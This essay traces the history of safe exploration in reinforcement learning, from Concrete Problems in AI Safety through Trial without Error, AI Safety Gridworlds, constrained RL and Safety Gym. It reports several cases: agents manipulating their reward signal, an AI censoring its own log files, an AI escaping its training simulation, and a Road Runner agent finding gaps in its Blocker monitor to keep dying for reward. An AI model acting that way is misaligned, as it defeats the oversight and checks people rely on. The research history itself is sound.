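In the early 2010s, most writing on the dangers of advanced AI was philosophical. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, discussed machines that would surpass people in almost every ability. No such machine existed, so researchers had nothing to test. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes how it grew from "pure speculation" into an academic subject. Machine learning researchers who wanted to contribute needed problems they could study on existing systems. Safe exploration was one of the few that already had algorithms, theorems and a real example of failure, a wrecked helicopter.

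### What earlier agendas said about exploration

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the agenda behind the letter, divided the technical work into verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (making sure a system that meets its specification has no unwanted effects), security, and human control of the system once it is running.

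Russell and colleagues do not include exploration by a learning agent among their topics. They come closest under verification, where they write that much remains to be done before anyone can be confident that a learning agent "will learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic contexts". That concerns what the agent has learned by the end of training, not the damage it does while learning. They also mention adaptive control and warn that very capable RL agents may try to manipulate their own reward signals.

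The Institute's longer list of questions for grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, also omits exploration, although it is detailed enough to include a question about whether an AI could censor its own log files by inserting control characters. The survey also reports an argument that the control problem changes in kind once AI passes human ability. On this view, researchers should build "compelling deductive arguments" for a solution before they test it, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei would soon recommend.

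Amodei and colleagues credit informal essays by two of their co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, with inspiring parts of their paper. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) encouraged other researchers to set out their views of the risks, and looked for near-term research that would serve long-term goals. Christiano's post *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), published less than four weeks before the joint paper, was more closely related to exploration. It defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph on a residential street and hitting someone.

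An RL agent normally learns about a penalty only by incurring it. Christiano avoided this by assuming a judge, perhaps a quality analyst, who can read a record of observations and actions and decide whether the agent made a catastrophic decision. The judge can assess invented records as well as real ones, so the agent can learn that a crash is bad before it takes any real action. In the ideal version, a computer searches every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever it finds one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, it adds a record of what happened to the training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search.

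Nobody could carry out that search, because even with only ten possible observations per step, a 20-step episode has 10²⁰ possible observation sequences. Christiano therefore suggested training a second AI to play the part of the environment and rewarding it for making the agent fail. If the second AI cannot make the agent fail within a set number of attempts, the real episode begins. He thought this approach had serious problems and would not work without other techniques.

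Christiano describes two versions of the problem. In the online version, which includes safe exploration, a single real-world catastrophe counts as complete failure, whenever it happens. In the batch version, the agent trains first and catastrophes during training carry no penalty, so safe exploration is assumed to be unnecessary. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up post on learning with catastrophes, points out that if an AI could escape its training simulation, allowing it to fail there would no longer be acceptable.

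### One problem in five

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared on 21 June 2016. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. Amodei had worked on speech recognition, where a system trained on clear American speech could do very well and then fail badly on an unfamiliar accent. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he said he had found a fair amount of research on such failures, but it was scattered and often tied to particular applications. He had also read Bostrom and found him thought-provoking. The paper was meant to fall between that research and Bostrom's work, by drawing general lessons about how learning systems go wrong from systems that people were building or soon would be.

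Amodei and colleagues call harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend an accident, and sort their five problems by where the design went wrong:

- The objective is wrong. The system may do damage that its objective ignores (negative side effects), or earn its reward by a trick (reward hacking).
- The objective is right, but checking it often costs too much. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
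- The objective is right, but the system has not learned enough. It may do harm while experimenting (safe exploration), or meet conditions unlike those it trained in (distributional shift).

An agent with perfect beliefs would have no trouble with the last group, so on this classification safe exploration is a problem of ignorance that goes away once the agent knows enough.

Amodei and colleagues also call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems and refer readers to two existing surveys for details. In the interview, Amodei said their work on it mostly summarized earlier research and suggested ways to connect that research to recent advances. The other problems gained more from the paper. Side effects and reward hacking had little literature of their own. Safe exploration already had a name and a research community, so the paper mainly brought it a new audience.

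### The argument against hard-coded protections

Engineers could often keep a learning machine safe with a fixed rule. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that overrides its policy and spins its propellers to gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground. They accept that such rules work well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubt that such rules would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where there are too many possible failures to list.

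A grid with just 30 switches has about a billion possible settings, but a single rule ("never load a line beyond its rating") can exclude a vast number of them. Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to guard against. Amodei and colleagues give no case in which hard-coded protection had failed an RL agent. Their argument is a forecast based on the growing promise of RL, more complex environments and more autonomy. They worry less about systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, because those have fewer ways to do harm.

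They also thought that an agent could often predict danger without much information. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge to see which is safer. A typical RL agent in 2016 lacked even that, because it started with no knowledge of tigers, books or anything else.

The paper's warning that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random moves refers to bootstrapped DQN, a method that Ian Osband and colleagues had published earlier in 2016. The agent keeps several different estimates of how good each action is, picks one at random at the start of an episode, and acts on it until the end. It can therefore pursue a plan over many steps, whereas epsilon-greedy only adds occasional random moves. In a long corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random takes 400 steps on average to get 20 squares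 from its start, in either direction. An agent that commits to going right gets there in 20. Committing is a great improvement if there is a reward 20 squares to the right, but if there is a lift shaft, the agent falls in much sooner. Amodei and colleagues report no experiment on this, but the corridor example suggests they were right to worry, because whatever makes such a method good at finding distant rewards also makes it good at reaching distant hazards.

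### Six ways to explore more safely

Amodei and colleagues describe six general routes. One is to change what the agent maximises, so that rare disasters count for more. Suppose an aggressive flying style earns 10 points on 95 flights out of 100 and −100 on the other five, when the helicopter crashes. It averages 4.5 points, while a gentle style earns 4 every time. An ordinary RL agent maximises the average, so it flies aggressively. An agent could instead maximise its conditional value-at-risk, the average over its worst outcomes (here the worst 5%). That figure is −100 for the aggressive style and 4 for the gentle one, so this agent flies gently. Some researchers had already adapted standard RL algorithms to this criterion, but nobody had tested such methods with deep neural networks. The approach also has a limitation. If the agent has to learn about crashes by flying aggressively, its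 first crash comes on the 20th flight on average, and it then has only one example of the outcomes that are supposed to guide it.

Demonstrations can reduce or even remove the need to explore. The paper draws on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter work and on inverse RL, in which the computer watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. Neural networks had recently improved these methods, which led Amodei and colleagues to hope that a small set of demonstrations might be enough even for advanced systems. If the agent still had more to learn, it could start from the demonstrated policy and stay close to it.

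Simulation is another option, although Amodei and colleagues expected that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary. An agent could learn in simulation what is dangerous, then explore more conservatively in the real world. They also asked how a designer could safely make small policy updates in systems that repeatedly cycle between learning and use, given plentiful but inaccurate simulated data and accurate real data from older policies.

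In bounded exploration, the agent may take any action inside a region where even the worst one is tolerable. The paper's example is a quadcopter flying high enough for a person or another policy to rescue it. If regaining control takes two seconds, a falling quadcopter drops about 20 metres first and needs more height to stop, so the region's floor has to be well above 20 metres. This approach covers Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of staying where actions are reversible, but it is less strict. Harm inside the region may be either recoverable or limited in size, so the agent can take a small irreversible step, which would be forbidden if it always had to be able to return.

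Trusted policy oversight replaces the fixed region with a test of each action. The designer supplies a model of the environment and a policy known to be safe, and the agent may take an action only if the model predicts that the policy could recover from it. The quadcopter can dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull it out. This allows more exploration than a fixed minimum height, but if the model even slightly overestimates how quickly the quadcopter can stop descending, the test can allow a fatal dive.

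The last route is to ask a person before doing anything risky. In the earlier example of a million training steps with 5% random actions, the agent takes 50,000 such actions. At ten seconds each, a person would need 139 hours to judge them all. Judging only the riskiest 1% would take less than an hour and a half, but then the agent has to recognise risky actions that it has never tried. Amodei and colleagues identify this as a key challenge. They add that the agent needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. This is easier for a helicopter, which can hover, than for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

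Most of this came from robotics, control engineering and existing RL research. For bounded exploration alone, the references include Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the SafeMDP algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues (published the same month), a method for tuning robots safely, and robust control. Amodei and colleagues cite no earlier work for simulation, which they describe as already common for robots, and none for trusted policies or human oversight. The last two weren't really new, though. Hans and colleagues had given their simulated gas turbine a backup policy in 2008, and García and Fernández's survey covered agents that ask a teacher for advice. The paper mainly added the link between human oversight and the wider problem of scalable oversight. Robotics researchers had usually assumed the teacher was available, whereas Amodei and colleagues treated the teacher's attention as a scarce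 resource that the agent has to learn to use well.

### A proposed test of foresight

The paper suggests experiments for each of its problems. For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues proposed a suite of toy environments in which careless agents would run into catastrophes but clever ones could predict the danger. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already did this to some extent, but their catastrophes could be idiosyncratic, so an agent might learn to avoid craters without learning anything about danger in general.

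The suite would therefore contain many conceptually different traps, "covering both physical and abstract catastrophes", and the eventual aim was a single agent design that could learn to avoid disaster in all of them. The idea was modelled on bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks that each tested a different kind of reasoning. Amodei and colleagues do not define an abstract catastrophe, but deleting a company's only copy of its accounts would presumably qualify, since it causes no physical damage.

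Such a suite would be difficult to build. The traps must follow some pattern, or even a clever agent could not predict them, but if the pattern is too simple, an agent could pass by learning that pattern alone. The score would also have to include what happens when the agent first meets a trap, not only how well its final policy avoids the traps.

### What the wider definition changed

Earlier researchers had mostly worried about the machine itself and the people near it, but an agent that runs a power grid can harm people hundreds of miles away. The idea of abstract catastrophes also widened the meaning of damage, from broken rotors and injured bystanders to anything with a sufficiently terrible reward. The examples in the safe exploration section changed less than the definition did. Apart from the grid and the rescue operation, they are mostly familiar ones: helicopters, a quadcopter,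 industrial controllers and a Mars rover.

The standard for acceptable risk also became vaguer. Moldovan and Abbeel had required the probability that the agent could return to stay above a threshold the user chose. Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This standard has the advantage that it can permit a useful irreversible action, but somebody has to estimate both the harm and the value before the agent has explored, when neither is known.

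The largest change was in whether designers were expected to know the hazards. The builders of turbines and rovers could usually list them. The case against hard-coding depends on the assumption that the builders of future agents could not, which also causes problems for the six routes. A designer who cannot list the dangers of a power grid will also struggle to mark out a region where every action is tolerable, or to write a simulator that includes the dangers nobody thought of. Demonstrations seldom show what the expert is avoiding. Human oversight is affected least, because a person can sometimes recognise a danger on sight that they would never have listed, but it is also the route that Amodei and colleagues thought hardest to scale. In most cases, they presented adapting existing methods to newer RL systems as future work.

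### How the authors presented it

Google and OpenAI described the paper differently. On Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and called the five problems long-term research questions that were "minor issues today". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the same problems "very practical" and reported that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its collection of RL test environments. Both descriptions were fair, since the harms lay mostly in the future but researchers could start on the experiments at once.

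In the August interview that Conn published, Amodei said the reaction had been even more positive than he expected. News stories had presented the paper as the work of serious engineers, in contrast to the usual talk of killer robots. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed fears about long-term risk, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". People who did worry about long-term risk also liked the paper. Amodei was describing the reception of his own work, but two years later Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, still counted the paper among the most important pieces on the subject.

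Amodei illustrated safe exploration with a child who has never touched a stove. The child may be learning in the right way and still burn someone, so parents keep children away from the worst dangers while letting them try things. When the conversation turned to the extreme scenarios in Bostrom's work, he named side effects and reward hacking, rather than safe exploration, as the problems most closely connected to them, though he added that all five were relevant.

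Amodei disagreed with the long-term risk community mainly about tactics. He was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted to work on problems he could test. Each experiment would help him learn which part of a suspected problem was real and what to try next. The Institute's survey, by contrast, had put deductive arguments first. Amodei's approach was appealing for safe exploration because researchers could count an agent's disasters in a game without hurting anyone.

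In January 2017, after moving to OpenAI, Amodei gave a talk about software for training agents on games and other computer programs, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017). He listed the five problems again and used videos to illustrate safe exploration, reward hacking and distributional shift. His colleague Andrej Karpathy helped make the safe exploration demonstration.

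### Accidents that better algorithms would not have prevented

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, objected to the original paper's account of how accidents happen. For three of the five problems, they looked for real cases that fitted the description and asked what had gone wrong. For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collect data on public roads to improve their software.

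In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists focused on these failures of perception. Raji and Dobbe argue that such failures were to be expected from products that were in effect still being tested, and that the safety measures around them mattered more. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board took a similar view. Uber's safety operator had been looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and the Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the car, but relied on it too much and did not react.

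Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research focuses too much on what developers control, such as the reward and the training conditions, and too little on engineering practice, organisations and the people a system affects. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past technological disasters to make a broader version of this argument. Its recommendations include senior safety staff, rewards for employees who are habitually critical, and honest reviews after near misses. It holds that such measures can improve safety but that the work is never complete.

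A company that tests unfinished software among pedestrians is doing much the same as Abbeel and Ng did with their helicopter, although the company does the exploring and not the algorithm. The helicopter never flew just to gather data, but its flights still counted as exploration because they put an unfinished policy at risk in order to improve it. This weakens the objection that neither car was exploring in the sense that Amodei and colleagues meant. Neither car tried an action that looked worse in order to learn from it, and both misread a scene, which looks more like a failure under unfamiliar conditions.

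Amodei and colleagues could also answer that they had limited their subject on purpose. They said they strongly supported work on fairness, policy and other social questions, but left it to others. Even with a good safety culture, managers at a power company would still need a method for telling which of an agent's untried actions might black out a city. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) takes a position in between. It credits AI safety with widening the usual technical view of a system, but adds that researchers in such fields do not always widen it enough.

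The Uber crash nevertheless raises a problem for the sixth route, human oversight. Amodei and colleagues worried that an agent would ask its supervisor too many questions, or ask them too quickly. They did not consider a supervisor who was looking at a phone, or a manager who never checked. Improving the agent's judgement of risk would not help if nobody were there to answer its questions.

The Tempe crash also exposes a gap in Amodei and colleagues' standard for acceptable exploration, which weighs harm against the value of what the agent learns. Uber stood to gain most of that value, and a pedestrian who had not agreed to the risk bore the harm. They could have addressed this with an idea from their own discussion of side effects, where they write that the real aim is to avoid "negative externalities", the costs that one party's actions impose on others. They did not apply it to exploration,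 where the people at risk are often not the ones who benefit from the learning.

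## Algorithms and benchmarks from AI safety teams, 2017 to 2019

Amodei and colleagues had suggested that an agent could ask a person before doing anything risky. A year later, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a stricter arrangement, in which a person watches every action and blocks the dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work, although its list of research questions had omitted exploration.

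### A person who blocks dangerous moves

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe. They counted an action as catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A self-driving car may go too slowly while it learns, for instance, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Their procedure has three steps:

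1. A person watches a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The computer has recorded every proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to make the same decisions.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays in place for good.

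Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to stop any action that looked even slightly dangerous, as long as the agent could still learn the game, because allowing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game does real harm, so "Trial without Error" (2017) defined one outcome in each of three games as a catastrophe. An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

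| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

At the lower rate, the Road Runner agent would still die about a thousand times in ten million frames.

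A correction at the last moment could prevent all three catastrophes. The person only had to recognize the danger and steer away, and did not need to play well. Many real accidents can't be prevented so late. The same was true of Hans and colleagues' simulated gas turbine, where blocking the final step would not have prevented the damage because it was already unavoidable three steps earlier.

Oversight failed at first in Road Runner because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes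 correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table. The agent had found the Blocker's mistakes without needing to understand it, by trying things at random and repeating whatever earned reward.

#### Why a large penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for each catastrophe but without blocking any of their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in the rest of the episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate never fell to zero.

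In Pong, the agent kept attempting the forbidden move mainly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops getting examples of what happens there, and its network gradually changes until it no longer rates the zone as bad. Saunders and colleagues checked this by counting how often a trained agent attempted the move. With learning switched on, it made 0.012 attempts per episode, or 0.079 when the randomness was removed from its choices. With both learning and randomness switched off, it made none. While the agent was learning, the probability of a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Reducing random exploration to zero may therefore not prevent accidents while the agent is still learning.

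#### How long somebody would have to watch

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophes to learn from, and the person has to sit through everything that happens in between. Saunders and colleagues estimated the total time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time the person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

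C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Collecting the 120 examples took little time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After it had learned to stay out, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that reliably from the start, collecting the same examples would have taken about 110 days. Gathering training data for the Blocker therefore takes much longer when the agent is safer.

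Rare dangers cause the same difficulty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take a person a year or more. At 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale, and suggested ways to save time. The agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, or the person could take breaks while the agent is somewhere familiar. But taking breaks would require a program that decides when to call the person back. It must never miss a new danger, which is close to the problem the person was there to solve.

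Robotics researchers still use human intervention in this way. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most such systems require the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and supply the correction. Its method gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps a person as a backup.

### A robot on an island

Amodei and colleagues had also proposed a suite of toy environments with many different traps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, presented a suite with a wider purpose. Its grids, at most ten squares by ten, cover eight safety problems, only one of which is safe exploration.

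In that task, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. It is given its distance from the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, and has to keep that distance above zero throughout training. One move changes the distance by at most 1, so a robot two steps from water can move in any direction without entering it. The SafeMDP algorithm had used the same kind of reasoning about slopes on Mars.

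Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. The task allowed no entries, because water breaks the robot. Rainbow's share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over 900,000 steps, for a total of about 455,000 random moves, so a hundred or so entries is few by comparison.

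Neither algorithm could use the distance reading, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the task is. It does show that standard RL algorithms had no way to use a safety rule that was separate from the reward.

The choice of algorithm can matter a lot, as in another of the grids, where the robot can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points. After drinking it, 90% of the robot's moves are random and it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow, which normally uses a form of Q-learning, learned to drink the whisky. When Leike and colleagues gave it Sarsa's update rule, it learned to walk around the flask. Q-learning and Sarsa had differed in the same way on Sutton and Barto's cliff, because only Sarsa allows for the agent's own random moves.

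#### An argument for giving it lower priority

Leike and colleagues scored each task with a performance function, which measures what the designer wants and is hidden from the agent. In *specification* problems, such as reward hacking, this function differs from the reward. They classed safe exploration as a *robustness* problem, in which the two are the same and the challenge is to earn the reward under difficult conditions.

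"AI Safety Gridworlds" argued that specification problems should probably have higher priority in safety research than robustness problems. A more robust agent usually earns more reward, so training already encourages robustness, but it gives an agent no reason to correct a faulty reward.

This argument works better for a finished policy than for the process of learning it. The robot on the island eventually learned to stay dry, as the argument predicts, but it learned this from accidents that broke more than 100 robots. If even one such accident is unacceptable, the problem needs a solution that doesn't depend on accidents.

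(Researchers have since reused the gridworlds to test newer agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text to language models, while *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them with descriptions that never mention safety, so that the agent has to discover the dangers through experience.)

### Keeping costs separate from rewards

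Constrained RL specifies the safety rule separately from the reward. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The designer can increase the fine, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell before training how many collisions a given fine will produce.

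Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed how much a robot's behaviour can depend on the size of the penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 per violation, the robot ran in its circle and left the safe area very often. With a penalty of 5, it committed few violations but never learned to earn any reward.

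The constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, avoids the need to choose a penalty. It adds one or more cost functions C₁, C₂, … to an ordinary MDP, each with a limit d₁, d₂, …. The expected total cost of a policy π has the same form as its expected return:

J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

The task is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

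where J(π) is the expected return. In the example of the car, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of collisions, and the algorithm works out the fine.

Ray and colleagues argued that safety engineers already think this way. A requirement usually has a point at which it is satisfied, and reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in practice. They also rejected Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety because it rules out useful irreversible actions, and replied to critics who thought a cost function would be as hard to specify correctly as a reward function.

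Defining safety by an average allows severe damage if it is rare enough. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover was safe if it could probably still get home, whereas an agent in a constrained MDP is safe if its average damage stays within a budget, however that damage is distributed. With a limit of 25 per episode, nine episodes with no damage and a tenth with damage of 250 are acceptable. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise such limits for treating rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) makes a similar point about drones, for which one brief violation can be a collision. A designer can write stricter constraints, such as a separate limit for every state, but most of the work that followed used the average.

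### Raising the price of a violation

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which researchers later also applied to language models. It turns the constraint back into a penalty but lets the size of the penalty change during training. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation". After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

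new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If costs are above the limit, the price rises. If they are below it, the price falls, though never below zero.

Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, λ is 0.5, α is 0.02, and the current policy has an average cost of 60. The new multiplier is

0.5 + 0.02 × (60 − 25) = 1.2.

For example, a shortcut might earn 1 point of reward and cause one collision, which has a cost of 1. Before the update, the shortcut was worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent had reason to take it. After the update, it is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so training pushes the agent away from it.

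A few more updates show the method's main weakness. The costs here are invented, but they follow a typical pattern:

| Update | Average cost per episode | Amount above the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 1.5 |

The penalty weight λ keeps rising until unsafe behavior drops below the limit, so it peaks just as the agent begins to meet the constraint. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and unsafe behavior may climb back over the limit before λ has risen enough to stop it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that these swings result naturally from the update rule, which control engineers would call integral control because it responds to accumulated error. Proofs that the method eventually satisfies the constraint also assume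 that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many violations before then.

Stooke and colleagues used the standard engineering remedy, making the penalty weight also depend on the present error and its trend. If the weight in the table also included 0.02 times the present excess, the same four costs would give 1.9, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.3, starting higher and beginning to fall one update sooner. Their method damped the swings and gave the best results up to then on OpenAI's benchmark. Researchers are still refining the rule, as in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026).

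### An attempt to stay within the limit at every step

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which restricts each update to policies whose action probabilities are, on average, within a distance δ of the current policy's. Data from the current policy are still a fairly good guide to what such a policy would do.

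CPO adds a condition on cost. From the current policy π_k it moves to the policy π that promises the most reward, subject to

J_C(π_k) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ d, and distance(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

If an error takes the policy so far over the limit that no nearby policy would be within it, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only moves the policy back toward the limit. It also calculates the penalty for violations from scratch at each update, which avoids the delay of gradually adjusting an old penalty.

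The predictions are approximate, and Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε measures how much the new policy's choices can raise the expected cost in the worst state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 140. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so with these values the bound rules out nothing. The bound explains why small steps help, but the evidence that CPO works has to come from experiments.

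In those experiments, simulated robots learned to run in circles without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually, but often overshot or overcorrected first. One four-legged robot behaved acceptably until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its costs rose sharply before λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

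### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. Joshua Achiam, who had led the work on CPO, worked on it with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had a Safe Exploration team in this period, and Achiam (2021) recalls the team in the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Ray and colleagues argued that safe exploration would become urgent once RL training moved out of simulators, where mistakes do no damage and where most of RL's successes had come from. They expected "a shift towards training directly in the real world" because simulators would not be good enough for very complex systems or for tasks that involve people, but they gave no date for it. Their examples went well beyond robots: an agent managing a power grid might damage it, a question-answering system might give false advice in a medical emergency, and a recommender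 system might show people extremist material.

#### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym is a simulator with three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The three tasks are moving to a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task comes in two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments. Another nine have no hazards, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can do the task at all.

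The robots have to avoid five kinds of hazard:

- dangerous areas on the ground;
- fragile vases;
- fixed pillars;
- wrong buttons;
- moving objects called gremlins.

The layout changes at random for every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, but every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot hits a vase. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can reduce the number of accidents, but it includes no accidents that permanently end learning, such as a helicopter crash.

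Achiam later acknowledged that these hazards are crude versions of those in robotics. In his thesis, he wrote that Safety Gym is useful for judging a learning algorithm but not for judging whether a system is safe to release.

#### Three measures

Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training, along with the reward and the cost per episode. They set the cost limit at 25 per episode, which corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

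They admitted that their choice of the cost rate was debatable. It counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit, because each one is a possible accident. But if one agent always has a cost of 25 per episode and another alternates between 0 and 50, both have a cost rate of 0.025, although the second breaks the limit half the time. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use a measure called cost regret, which adds up only the expected costs above the limit. It would be zero for the first agent and would keep growing for the second. However, cost regret leaves out the 25 unsafe steps that the first agent takes in every episode. Eckel and colleagues measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, to separate brief contacts from prolonged ones.

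#### The result for CPO

Ray and colleagues tested TRPO and a similar algorithm, PPO, with no constraint and with the Lagrangian method, and compared them with CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, relative to PPO with no constraint:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
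| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit. CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost and still exceeded the limit in almost every environment. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" because Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite two years earlier.

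Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that broke the safety limit below any agent that kept it. This rule placed the Lagrangian methods above CPO, even though CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either of them. With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian agents made almost no progress on their tasks, earning a relative reward of 0.00 with PPO and 0.05 with TRPO. Ordinary algorithms had taught the same robot to walk, so the difficulty was in learning to walk safely.

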